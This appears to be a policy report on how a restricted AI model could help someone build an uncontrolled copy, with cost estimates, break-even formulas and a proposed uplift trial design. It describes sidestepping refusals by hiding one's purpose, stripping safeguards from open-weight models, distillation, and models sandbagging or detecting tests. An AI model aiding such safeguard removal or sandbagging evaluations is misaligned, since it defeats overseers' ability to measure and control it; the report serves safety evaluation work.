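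None of these figures is a good guide to the models of 2026. Two concern image recognition, the third is a company's claim about its own product, and all three predate current post-training methods. On this evidence, a threefold improvement seems plausible and a sixfold one seems fast, though it can't be ruled out.

### Who could afford it

At $690 million, only large technology companies, very well-funded start-ups and governments could pay for the training run. At $26 million, many more companies could, along with the security services of smaller states. At $3.2 million, small companies, some university consortia and the richest criminal groups could also afford it, provided somebody would rent them several hundred chips for months.

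The programmer could not afford any of these. If he had $20,000, the price would have to fall by a factor of about 35,000. That would take nine and a half years with a threefold improvement each year, or nearly six years with a sixfold improvement.

Even with a restricted model's advice, he would still face the same obstacle of compute. But advice could be decisive for a group that already has almost enough money. The run that costs $3.2 million in the table would cost about $13 million if an inexperienced team got only a quarter as much useful work out of its chips. A model that taught the team to match the assumed rate would save it nearly $10 million, which might determine whether the team tries at all.

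Even for that group, pre-training would usually be a poor choice. The example covers three years, while the best open-weight models have been trailing the best closed ones by months, so anyone who waited for the cost to fall could download a better model in the meantime. The access effect therefore matters most if developers stop publishing their strongest models. It would then determine how long only a few actors had a dangerous ability.

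### Data, know-how and hardware as barriers

Sceptics can argue that falling prices make training a comparable system look easier than it is, because the leading companies have data, engineering knowledge and hardware that outsiders can't get. Pilz and colleagues accept much of this. Their model assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods, but they warn that leading companies discover many of those methods first and keep them private. Some of these companies also design their own chips.

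Data looks like the weakest of the three barriers. The paper cites a 2022 forecast that developers could run out of high-quality text by 2026 if their use of it kept growing at the same rate. Open-weight models have continued to improve this year, so a shortage has not stopped well-funded developers. For post-training, a person can use a stronger model's answers as data. Yu and colleagues gave guidance to an agent working on one of the base models. Its score fell by 3.5 points without the guidance on preparing data, and by 12.4 points without the guidance on running the training.

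That second result supports the sceptics on know-how, since it suggests that knowing how to run the training helped the agent more than knowing how to prepare the data. But the researchers had written that knowledge down, and the agent could use it immediately. The 300 papers in TrainExplorer's library are also open to anyone. Published know-how is therefore a weak barrier to someone with a capable agent.

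Secret know-how may be a stronger limit. Agents remain furthest behind the developers' versions in competition mathematics, where TrainExplorer scored 11.4% against 29.2%, and in creative writing (34.7% against 70.2%). Rank and colleagues expect that closing the gap will take distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods. The agents they tested rarely used reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 used it in only 3% of its tasks.

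The success of Chinese developers shows that such secrets do not hold back a large company for long, whether it discovers the methods itself, hires people who know them or trains on the answers of a rival's model. Those developers have experienced staff and large budgets, so their success is little evidence of what a few people with an AI assistant could do.

The sceptics' best argument is that hardware is hard to get. In every experiment described here, the researchers gave the agent a chip, so no agent had to find or pay for one. Given the numbers in the table, pre-training a frontier model is almost impossible for individuals and small groups, and will remain so for some years.

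The barrier is much lower for someone who adapts a public model. Rank and colleagues say that developers' own post-training takes thousands of chip-hours. At the prices they give, 5,000 chip-hours would cost between $12,500 and $15,000. The largest open-weight models would need more chip-hours, on many linked chips at once, but a small company or an organised criminal group could still afford a serious attempt. Their most likely shortfall is the skill to make the training run work.

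## Why refusing harmful requests does not prevent it

A restricted model can teach a small group much of the skill needed to adapt a large open-weight model. Its refusals will rarely prevent this, because the group's questions are about engineering.

Refusing harmful requests may not prevent unauthorised proliferation, because models refuse a request based on what the answer could directly do. The steps of building a model are ordinary engineering, and most people who ask about them have legitimate reasons. But the finished system has no safeguards unless its builder adds them, and may therefore supply what the restricted model refuses. If this argument is right, a model could get a perfect score on every test of refusing harmful requests and still make a great deal of harm possible.

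### What makes a model refuse

Kaunismaa and colleagues write that developers design safeguards to refuse queries that directly cause harm. A model should not write a recipe for a nerve agent, for example, because the recipe is dangerous as soon as someone has it. The safeguards are not designed to block questions about why a training run keeps crashing, because the answer itself harms nobody.

This is a sensible rule. A developer can usually tell from the text whether an answer contains a working cyberattack, but its later effects depend on what the reader does with it. A model that refused every request with a conceivable harmful use would refuse most questions about chemistry and nearly all questions about programming. Models also respond to what users say about their purpose, which is why the programmer stopped mentioning fraud.

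*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) concludes that testing models one at a time is inadequate, because even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing a malicious output. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) concludes that judging each answer separately misses the dangerous information that several safe answers can reveal together.

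Both papers are about people who keep using the restricted model while they work on something harmful, but someone who has built a copy no longer needs the original.

### Refusing to help people build models

Developers could also train their models to refuse this kind of help, but very few of the people who ask for it want an uncontrolled copy, so even an accurate filter would mostly turn away people with other aims.

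Suppose a million people a year ask a restricted model for help with training an AI system, and 100 of them want an uncontrolled copy. A filter that recognises 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would stop 90 people who want an uncontrolled copy and 9,999 who don't. These figures are invented, and the real share could be higher or lower. But the filter would have to be far more accurate, or the share far higher, for most of the people it stopped to be seeking an uncontrolled copy.

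A filter that looks for suspicious requests might stop safety researchers more often than fraudsters. Researchers who study how safeguards fail often have to remove them from a model or train one that lacks them. They will probably say so when they ask for help, whereas a programmer building an uncontrolled copy to commit fraud may ask only why his code has crashed.

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in which a restriction can reduce legitimate use more than it reduces misuse. They think restrictions on AI capabilities are warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and the intervention can be targeted. Help with building models could meet the first two conditions, at least for the most dangerous abilities, but it is hard to restrict in a targeted way.

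A developer could target some requests fairly precisely, such as a request to strip the refusals from a named open-weight model. Refusing that request would achieve little, since free tools can already strip them. General help with data and training runs is much more useful to someone building a copy, but a developer cannot refuse it without also refusing to help a large part of the software industry.

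Glukhov and colleagues proved that any defence that limits what individually safe answers reveal in combination must also make a model less useful. Their proof concerns dangerous knowledge, so it does not show how much usefulness a model would lose by refusing engineering help. The benefit of refusing would also depend on what refused customers did next. Many could switch to open-weight models, which already do small post-training jobs nearly as well as restricted ones.

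A developer might accept these drawbacks for a model far more capable than any available to the public. The model could, for example, refuse to produce large sets of training examples in one sensitive field but still help people debug their code. This narrower restriction would still affect some companies and universities that train specialised models.

### What the terms of use forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic already forbid some of this use by contract. Both companies let customers own the answers they receive but restrict what customers may do with them.

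As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar business customers from using its services to build a competing product, which includes training competing AI models, unless Anthropic approves. Customers also may not help anyone else try to do so. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives examples. Customers may train tools that classify, summarise or search text, as long as these do not compete with Anthropic's models, but may not train general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing.

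The help page is not entirely consistent. It opens with a broader rule that customers need written permission to use the service to train or develop any AI model, and it prohibits using Claude's answers as "training targets". Someone training a permitted classifier might well want to use Claude's answers that way.

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid consumers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Its terms for consumers elsewhere, which took effect in January 2026, contain the same rule. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers contained two exceptions. Customers could use output to develop models that mainly sort or classify data, provided they did not distribute or sell the models, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service.

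These rules are mainly about competition, so they fit the risk poorly. The programmer's fraud assistant writes open-ended text, so it probably breaks Anthropic's rule. A small classifier that picks out vulnerable people for him to defraud would not compete with Anthropic, although other rules against illegal use would cover it. A safety researcher may need permission to train an open-weight model on Claude's answers, even if the aim is to measure the danger.

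A contract also does not make a model refuse anything, and a criminal who is already planning fraud will not worry much about breaking it. The terms matter mainly because they give the company grounds to act once it notices a possible violation. Anthropic can suspend a business customer if it reasonably believes the customer is training a competing model, and OpenAI can close the account of a consumer who breaks its terms.

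### Watching accounts and checking identities

The company can more easily notice that the programmer is training a language model if it looks at his whole account instead of one answer at a time. Each of his questions reveals little, but together they make it obvious. OpenAI uses both automated systems and human reviewers to find content that breaks its rules.

The questions a person asks while training a model do not reveal why he is training it. A student working on a thesis might ask the same questions in the same order. One person's questions also give a reviewer much less evidence than a large distillation campaign does, and if he divides them between several companies, each company sees even less.

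The company could instead check who its customers are. Anderljung and Hazell describe "know your customer" checks, like those banks carry out, in which a developer compares its users with lists of known scammers, potential terrorists or organisations under American trade restrictions. Anthropic already requires business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use the service.

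Verified access would let a developer offer strong help with training models to people it has checked, and weaker help to everyone else. A safety researcher could then get help that an anonymous customer could not, so refusals would block less legitimate research. The developer could also give the police a name if an uncontrolled copy turned up later, and the prospect of being traced might deter some people.

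The programmer might still pass the check. He has a real name, a real job and no criminal record, and he can honestly say that he wants to learn how to train a model. Someone with a record could borrow or buy another person's account. Stricter checks, such as requiring an employer or university to vouch for the user, would stop more of these people but also exclude independent researchers, hobbyists and unaffiliated students.

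Verifying users suits an ability that only a few people need. Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview to selected defenders because relatively few organisations look for flaws in important software. Far more people train and adapt AI models, so a list of approved users would have to be very long or leave out most of the people with a good reason to be on it.

### Least-privilege models

*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, January 2026) proposes limiting what a model can do for each request, instead of relying on it to refuse. The proposal starts from an old rule of computer security, that each user or program should get only the access it needs for its task. A payroll clerk, for example, can open salary files but not the company's source code. Customers of a language model, by contrast, normally all get the same model with all its abilities, and a refusal only stops the model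 from using an ability it still has.

The proposal has three parts. A monitor collects information about a request, such as how risky it seems. An allocator uses this information to choose a privilege setting and can also consider the user's role. An enforcer then applies the setting inside the network as it generates the answer.

The enforcer relies on the fact that each layer of a network multiplies its input by a table of weights. Rauba and colleagues rewrite that table as a sum of simpler tables in a fixed order:

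W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

Here W(g) is the table that the layer uses at privilege setting g, and each term BA is one of the simpler tables. At the highest setting, the layer uses all the terms and works normally. At a lower setting, it leaves out the later terms, so it can do fewer computations. The developer can change g from one request to the next without altering the stored weights. Simply cutting terms out of a network would make it work badly, so the researchers first train it further at both high and low settings.

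They tested this on very small models. One, with about a billion parameters, had to decide whether the brackets in a line of text matched. As they lowered the setting, accuracy fell first on the hardest examples. When they started each example at a low setting and raised it only if the model was uncertain, the model was as accurate as it was when always using the highest setting, and the setting was lower on average. In a model with half a billion parameters, they found combinations of cuts that lowered scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, but not in other subjects.

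If this worked in a large model, it could help in the narrow case where someone collects answers in a sensitive science to train another model. A shop's customer-service assistant doesn't need advanced chemistry, so the developer could switch that ability off for the shop's account. Anyone who got hold of the account would then learn little chemistry from it. Tricks for getting past a refusal might also be less effective, because the model would be less able to answer.

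Least privilege would do much less about help with building models. It gives each request only the ability it needs, and repairing a training program takes a lot of programming ability whether a student or a fraudster asks. The allocator that sets the level of ability has no better information about the person's intentions than a filter does. Raising the level when the model is uncertain could even be counterproductive, because it gives the most ability to the hardest questions, which may be the ones that someone building a copy most needs answered.

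Combining least privilege with verified access would give the allocator better information, but people who pass the check would still pose the same problem. Rauba and colleagues say their method does not guarantee safety on its own. They warn that people might recover suppressed abilities through persistent prompting or further training, and that companies could misuse the method for hidden censorship or discriminatory levels of access. The tests show that selective suppression is possible in a small model, but not whether a developer could suppress model-building skill in a large one without making it worse at the rest of programming. That seems doubtful because the two skills overlap so much.

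### What the second model can supply

The third step of the argument, that the finished system has no safeguards unless its builder adds them, needs little defence. Anthropic gives the loss of safeguards as one reason for restricting the use of Claude's answers. Another is that it does not want customers to build competitors with its technology. Some builders will add their own safeguards, but the argument applies to people who want a system without restrictions.

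The argument could most easily fail at the fourth step, because a weak copy may comply with a request to design a weapon but get the chemistry wrong. Whether the copy can provide what the original model refuses depends on how much of the original's ability it has, and there is little evidence on that.

Even so, the conclusion follows from a fairly modest version of this step. A refusal score measures how often one model gives harmful answers. It does not count answers from other systems the model has helped someone build, so even a perfect score puts no upper limit on the harm the model makes possible. The argument does not show that this additional harm is large or likely. Determining when it would matter requires comparing it with the harm that gets past the refusals.

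### When a copy outweighs the leaks

Suppose people send a restricted model 10,000 harmful requests a year and it refuses 99.9% of them, so ten succeed. An uncontrolled copy with the same abilities would answer all 10,000. If the chance that such a copy appears in a given year is 0.1%, the expected number of harmful answers from it is also ten. If the chance is higher, the copy is expected to give more harmful answers than the restricted model.

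If the copy were only 40% as useful, its 10,000 answers would be worth 4,000 of the original's, and the break-even chance would rise to 0.25%. The general formula is:

break-even chance = (1 − r) ÷ (u × s)

Here r is the share of harmful requests that the restricted model refuses, u is how useful the copy is compared with the original, and s is the share of all harmful requests that would reach the copy. The number of requests cancels out, so it does not affect the result.

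| Assumptions | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|
| Refusals stop 99.9%; the copy is equally able and answers every request | 0.1% |
| The same, but the copy is 40% as useful | 0.25% |
| The same as the first row, but refusals stop 99% | 1% |
| The same as the first row, but the copy receives 1% of the requests | 10% |
| The copy is 40% as useful and receives 1% of the requests | 25% |
| The same as the first row, but the copy receives 0.1% of the requests | 100% |

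The result depends most on how many people can use the copy. The 0.1% figure assumes that the builder shares it with everyone who would otherwise have asked the restricted model. If the programmer keeps his system to himself and asks it ten harmful questions a year, it adds no more than the leaks do, even if he is certain to succeed. A copy that somebody publishes or rents out to other criminals is far more dangerous than a private one.

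Better refusals also lower the break-even chance. If a developer improves its refusals from 99.9% to 99.99%, only one request in the example succeeds, and a 0.01% chance of a shared copy is enough to outweigh it. The developer has still reduced the total harm, but a larger share of what remains now comes from shared copies, which further work on refusals will not prevent.

The formula must use only the extra chance of a copy that the restricted model's help creates, and it must count the copy only while it is ahead of public models. Suppose again that the copy takes four months to build and that public models catch up after six. During those six months, five harmful requests get past the restricted model's refusals. The copy is ahead of public models for only the last two months, when it answers about 1,667 requests. The break-even chance that a copy appears on this schedule is therefore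 5 divided by 1,667, or about 0.3%.

The example unrealistically treats all requests as equally harmful, which probably understates the danger of a copy. A person planning a serious attack needs many answers that fit together. Ten successful requests from different people may not complete anyone's plan, whereas a copy will answer one person's follow-up questions for as long as they like. People who seek out an uncontrolled copy may also be more determined than the average person who sends a harmful request.

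On the other hand, the 40% could be too high. It measures usefulness, whereas the roughly 40% in Kaunismaa et al. is a share of the performance gap. A copy that has closed that much of the gap may be useless for a demanding task.

The example shows that copies could be a bigger problem than leaks even if the chance of a copy is well under 1%, provided the copy is capable, widely shared and ahead of public models. If it falls far enough short on any one of these conditions, the leaks matter more. Nobody knows the real chance of a copy, so the example cannot show that copies are in fact the bigger problem.

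### Other barriers to harm

The owner of a copy still has to do something harmful with it. Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain. A person needs an AI system and other resources, then has to carry out the misuse, and the misuse has to reach its victims. Society can intervene at each stage. A design for a toxin does nothing until someone makes and distributes the toxin, and export controls connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention focus more on the chemicals than on information about them. A propaganda campaign needs social media accounts that look authentic.

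Some of these barriers also make it harder to build the copy. Cloud companies and chip sellers probably already check many of their customers to comply with American trade restrictions, and Anderljung and Hazell suggest extending such checks to other likely wrongdoers. That could stop a known criminal group from renting several hundred chips, but it would be less effective against someone who needs one chip for a few days.

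The later barriers are considerable for chemical weapons but lower for hacking and fraud, because a capable model can do much of the work itself and the remaining obstacles are mostly the victim's own defences.

These barriers reduce the harm from a copy, but they also reduce the harm from a restricted model that someone has tricked, and by the same proportion. If only one in a hundred dangerous answers leads to an attack, the number that lead to attacks is 100 times smaller than the number of answers, both for the ten leaked answers in the example and for the copy's 10,000. The break-even chance therefore stays at 0.1%. Other barriers are a good reason to think the total danger is smaller than the number of answers suggests, but they do little to justify testing only whether a model refuses harmful requests, unless they stop the users of a copy more often than they stop everyone else.

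## What an evaluation would need to measure

Researchers appear to have tested only parts of this threat model. Tests of refusals don't measure what a user can do with answers that look harmless. PostTrainBench and the tests of self-proliferation don't include a human user. Kaunismaa and colleagues showed that a restricted model's answers can make another model more dangerous, but experienced researchers did the training. No published test appears to measure whether someone like the programmer gets further with a restricted model than he would without one.

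### What the companies' thresholds cover

The largest developers publish safety frameworks that define which levels of ability they consider dangerous and describe what they will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all include thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research.

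| Company | Level | What it takes to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated R&D | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI | High | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | The model fully automates AI research, for example by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
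| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster than it has been historically |
| Google DeepMind | Automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

All five levels concern the pace or automation of AI research. A model that did little for experts could turn thousands of beginners into competent builders of AI systems without reaching any of these levels. Google DeepMind may judge its research levels partly by its own progress, because it does not expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into such research than it does. That makes sense for measuring pace, but the progress of Google's researchers would not show how much a model helps a beginner.

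Google DeepMind comes closest to describing the threat when it explains why a model at the acceleration level needs strong security. It warns that unrestricted access to such a model could help a "threat actor" progress to more powerful ones. But it has a stolen model in mind, so it recommends protecting the weights. OpenAI similarly requires only stronger security for a model at its High level for AI research, although it requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at the High level for biology or hacking.

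Anthropic uses the broadest wording. At its research threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that no user or team, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using their products. At its threshold for basic chemical and biological weapons, it recommends a weaker version about individuals and small teams. Both recommendations would arguably cover someone who caused a catastrophe with a copy that Claude had helped them build. However, the measures Anthropic lists are meant to address the tricking of models, violations of its usage policy and theft. It also presents the recommendations as goals for the whole industry, which it cannot commit to meeting alone.

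Until October 2024, Anthropic's basic security standard addressed part of this problem by including protection against distillation. Anthropic then removed that commitment because it judged that models held to that standard were not yet capable enough to be dangerous, but it said distillation remained a concern for more capable models.

So none of the three companies has a threshold for a model that helps an outsider build an uncontrolled system. This may change at OpenAI. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has been revising its framework since the summer. Another OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has risk tiers for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for AI development.

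### The claim to test

"Models can help people build AI" is too vague to test, because almost any result would confirm it. A testable version has to specify who gets the help, what else they have and what they must produce:

An evaluation would need to measure whether a person of skill P, with budget B, time T and model M, produces a system whose ability is at least X and whose level of restriction is at most Y.

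For the programmer, P might be someone who writes simple programs but has never trained a model, with B at $5,000 and T at eight weeks. X could be 80% of the restricted model's score on a fixed set of tasks. Y could be a refusal rate of no more than 5% on requests that the restricted model always refuses. The same system has to meet both conditions, because the restricted model already meets X, and a public model without refusals easily meets Y but may fail X.

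Some people will succeed and others will not, so the result is a success rate:

S(M) = the share of people with P, B and T who reach both X and Y using M

Uplift = S(restricted model) − S(best alternative)

The choice of P, B and T can decide the outcome. Anthropic's weapons thresholds use two standards. One is an individual or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the other is a programme with millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. An evaluation of unauthorised proliferation would need at least two such groups, because beginners are short of skill and probably money, whereas a well-funded team may only need help with the hardest problems.

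X needs to be defined both as a share of the restricted model's ability and as an absolute level, because the performance gap recovered does not show whether a system is capable enough to do serious harm.

### What to record

A single success rate would hide important differences between attempts. One person might succeed in a weekend for $50, while another might take two months and spend $5,000. Researchers would need to record six outcomes.

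| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ability retained | Scores on unseen tasks, alongside the restricted model's scores | Training on the test, or answers with the right vocabulary and the wrong content |
| Restrictions lost | The share of normally refused requests that the system answers usefully | Counting every answer as a success, however bad it is |
| Independence from the provider | The same tests on a machine with no connection to any AI company | A system that forwards hard questions to the restricted model |
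| Cost | All spending on hardware, data and AI services | Leaving out failed attempts |
| Time | Hours of work and days from start to finish | Counting only the final training run |
| Expertise needed | Success rates at several levels of prior skill, with a log of human help | A friend or technician who fixes the hardest problem |

An evaluation would need to measure whether the system is independent of the restricted model, which is easy to overlook. A participant could write a program that sends every difficult question to the restricted model and presents the replies as its own. The program would score very well on ability, but the restricted model's developer could switch it off by closing one account. A model adapted through a company's fine-tuning service has the same weakness.

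Expertise is the hardest to measure because people are poor judges of their own. Researchers could give participants a short practical test beforehand, such as repairing a small training program, rather than ask them to rate themselves. They could then see whether the restricted model mainly helps people with low scores or people who could almost do the work without it.

### Four groups of participants

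To isolate what the restricted model contributes, researchers would randomly assign people of similar skill to groups that differ only in which assistant they can ask for help. Everyone would have the same budget and deadline, and could download the same open-weight models to build from.

1. No AI, only search engines, textbooks and public code.

2. The best open-weight model.

3. The restricted model as the developer sells it, with its refusals, filters and account monitoring.

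4. A helpful-only version of the restricted model, which has no refusal training.

The difference between the open-model arm and the no-AI arm shows how much AI help adds that no company can now withdraw. Comparing the restricted model as deployed with the best open model gives the uplift that matters most here, because the open model is the programmer's actual alternative. The gap between the deployed and helpful-only versions shows how much the safeguards prevent. Comparing the helpful-only version with the open model shows how much uplift the restricted model would give if those safeguards failed.

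Two invented sets of results show why all four arms are useful.

| Assistant | Success rate, case A | Success rate, case B |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 5% |
| Best open model | 20% | 20% |
| Restricted model as deployed | 22% | 38% |
| Helpful-only version | 40% | 40% |

In case A, the restricted model could help a great deal but its safeguards stop most of that help, while in case B they make almost no difference. If refusals rarely affect engineering help, as argued in the previous section, a trial should produce something like case B, and a result like case A would be strong evidence against that argument. If the helpful-only version did no better than the open model, the restricted model would add nothing, whatever its safeguards.

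The companies' frameworks mostly use older baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. One advantage of a fixed baseline is that it exposes small increases in risk that add up from one release to the next. The no-AI arm would show that growth, and the open-model arm would show how much of it any one restricted model could still affect.

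The no-AI arm would be awkward to run. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and participants working at home could secretly consult a chatbot. They would also have to agree not to ask the model they were adapting for advice. Supervised computers would solve most of these problems but make a trial of several weeks expensive.

In the open-model comparison, participants in the restricted and helpful-only arms should also have access to the open model, because a real person could switch to it whenever the restricted assistant refused. Otherwise, the trial would underestimate the combined effect of using both kinds of assistant.

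### Willingness and ability

If participants using the deployed model do badly, the model may have lacked the ability to help or may have refused. A clever prompt will not give a model an ability it lacks, but a new trick or software update may stop it from refusing. In the self-replication experiments by Air and colleagues, refusals more than halved GPT-5.4's overall success rate, so that rate understated its ability.

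OpenAI already tests dangerous abilities using a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, along with the best available supporting software. The same approach would suit this trial. Researchers could then test willingness separately, and much more cheaply, by sending the deployed model a fixed set of requests for help with building AI and varying the user's stated purpose. One version would give no reason, another would mention safety research, and a third would openly describe fraud. The researchers would count refusals and check the quality of the answers, because a model might respond politely but leave out the useful part.

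This test would also measure how often the model refuses legitimate users. If the model refused the safety researcher more often than the person who gave no reason, the developer would know that its filter was stopping the wrong people.

The helpful-only version must come from the same underlying model as the deployed one. If the developer made it months earlier or trained it less, refusals won't account for all of the difference between the arms. Only the developer, or a third party it trusts, can arrange this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give four independent evaluators access to unreleased models, training data and other internal material. They plan to assess whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring catches them when they don't. A trial of how much models help outsiders would need similar access, but it is not among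 the assessments reported.

### Safe stand-ins

A fully realistic trial would be dangerous because each success would create an uncontrolled copy. Researchers could reduce this danger by replacing both the target system and its restrictions with harmless equivalents.

Researchers could use small open-weight models with abilities far below the level of concern. They could train one of these models to refuse something harmless, such as questions about gardening, and ask participants to produce a version that answers them. If that version explains how to prune roses, the participant has removed the restriction. Nobody has to make a model that discusses weapons, and the researchers can check the answers without special security.

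An evaluation could also use a stand-in for an ability that public models do not yet have. Researchers could invent a small programming language and give its manual only to the restricted model. Participants would try to build a system that can write correct programs in the language without help from the restricted model. A computer could check the programs, which would avoid much of the difficulty of judging written instructions. This version would measure only how well an ability transfers, because people in the other arms would have no way to learn the language.

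A trial that uses an invented restriction would provide little evidence of a model's willingness to help remove real safeguards, because the model has no reason to refuse to help someone build a better gardening assistant. The separate test of willingness would have to cover that. Real safeguards may also be harder to remove than a restriction that researchers added quickly, so the researchers would need to use the developers' own training methods and check that standard removal tools work about as well on the harmless restriction as on real ones.

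Having people train small models can show where they get stuck and which assistant helps them most, but not how likely they would be to succeed with a large model, for the same reasons that limit PostTrainBench. However, a beginner who fails to train a small model after eight weeks is unlikely to manage the engineering of a much larger one.

Researchers could test this by repeating the trial at several model sizes. If the restricted model's uplift stayed about the same from one billion to 14 billion parameters, that would be some evidence that it stays the same at larger sizes. The series should include at least one model too large for a single chip, because the engineering changes at that point and researchers would otherwise have to extrapolate past it.

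### Separate steps or the whole project

It is cheaper to test each step separately than to give someone the whole project. One group might prepare data while another trains a model from data that the researchers supply, and neither has to wait for the other. But even high success rates on the steps can produce a low rate for the whole. Suppose a project has five steps and each success is independent of the others:

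0.80⁵ ≈ 33%

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

A model that raises the success rate on each step of a project from 80% to 95% adds 15 percentage points per step, but 44 points to the chance of completing the whole project. Tests of separate steps can therefore make a large uplift look modest.

Success rates on individual steps can also make an improvement look more important than it is. Suppose a project has five steps. With the weaker assistant, 80% of people complete each of the first four, but only 10% manage the fifth, which is getting hold of suitable hardware. About 4% then complete the whole project (0.80⁴ × 0.10). Raising the success rate on each of the first four steps to 95% brings this to only 8%.

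Real steps are unlikely to be independent. If the same capable people pass every step, the success rate for the whole project could be as high as 80% in the first example. People can also try again when they notice a failure. With two independent attempts at each step, a success rate of 80% per step rises to 96%, and the whole project succeeds about 82% of the time. Unnoticed mistakes lower the rate. A participant may prepare flawed data and train on it without seeing an error message, and the fault will appear only when the finished system gives bad answers. A test that gives everyone correct data at the start would miss this kind of mistake.

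Researchers need some end-to-end trials, in which each person attempts every step. They can also test each step separately to explain the results, since these tests show where people fail and are cheap enough to repeat whenever a new model comes out.

### How many people it would take

In a biology trial published in 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory work, some with the help of AI models from mid-2025 and some without AI. Few participants succeeded in either group (5.2% with AI and 6.6% without).

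These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical. A rough 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a decrease of about 9 percentage points to an increase of about 6. The trial is good evidence that those models did not transform the novices' chances, but it does not rule out that the models nearly doubled them.

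The number of people a trial needs depends on the success rates and on the size of the difference it has to detect. A common approximation is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each arm, and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The figure 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the trial's power) and a 5% chance of reporting one in either direction when there is none. Telling a 10% success rate from a 25% one requires 97 people per arm by this formula, or 100 by a slightly more exact version.

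| Success rates to tell apart | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | About 30 |
| 10% and 25% | About 100 |
| 5% and 15% | About 140 |
| 5% and 10% | About 430 |

Four arms of 100 people each would need 400 participants. Testing three comparisons while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% would require about a third more. A realistic project would make the study much more expensive. Karnofsky's illustrative standard for a weapons project was $50,000 and six months. Giving 400 people those resources would take 200 person-years and up to $20 million, excluding wages.

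Researchers would need fewer participants if they scored every finished system instead of only recording success or failure, because a participant who got most of the way there would still provide information. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (the standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary) takes about 63 people per arm. But the average score can rise because many useless systems improved slightly, so researchers would also have to check whether the restricted model produced more systems above the level that matters.

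Evaluators could choose an easier project, so that perhaps 10% of people succeed without the restricted model. That would make the trial more informative about the assistants but less informative about the real risk, which may involve a project that nearly everyone fails.

### When the results would mislead

A trial can underestimate a model because the participants use it badly. Evaluators call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". A beginner may ask vague questions, ignore good advice or give up after a failed run that an experienced user would repair in minutes. Participants also have less reason to persist than a criminal who expects to make money. Researchers could offer a large bonus for success and some training beforehand in how to work with an AI agent, but too much training would change P, the skill level they set out to test. Supporting software and techniques also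 keep improving, so OpenAI treats the result of any single evaluation as a lower bound on what people may later achieve.

More elicitation makes an evaluation more realistic only up to a point, and nobody knows exactly where that point is. Anthropic's early rules required evaluators to use 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation. In 2024, the company replaced that figure with a general aim to match the efforts of likely adversaries, because specific methods went out of date.

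Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI uses the term sandbagging for responses to an evaluation that differ significantly from a model's performance in real conditions, and proposes to assume a cautious upper limit where it cannot prevent this. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. A trial with human participants is partly protected, because their questions about crashed programs and messy data look like those of ordinary customers, and they could send them from ordinary accounts over several weeks. A request to remove a restriction on gardening advice would look much odder, so researchers might do better to choose a restriction that a business could plausibly have added.

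Results also go out of date. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones had replaced them by the time the results appeared. Uplift can change even if the restricted model stays the same. If somebody publishes a better open model, the alternative improves and uplift shrinks. New agent software may then increase uplift again. A trial that took several months to organise and eight weeks to run could have measured a difference that no longer exists.

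OpenAI and Google DeepMind handle similar problems by combining frequent automated tests with slower investigations. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, then uses "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and outside experts, to check what the results mean. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels to give warning before a model is likely to reach one. For unauthorised proliferation, an agent could attempt the stand-in project without a human whenever a new model came out. A full human trial, perhaps once a year, would show how well the agents' scores predict what people achieve.

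### Setting a threshold

Setting a threshold means choosing the level of uplift that would justify action. One starting point is to estimate how many extra copies the model's help could create. Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to build a copy, and the restricted model raises each person's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. The chance of at least one extra copy is about 10% a year. That matches the break-even chance in the earlier comparison with leaked answers, for a fully capable copy that received 1% of all harmful requests.

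No affordable trial could detect a very small uplift. Even if none of 100 participants succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%. A developer therefore cannot take "no significant difference" to mean that the model is safe. A threshold that required proof of harm would also give developers a reason to run small trials, since these rarely detect it.

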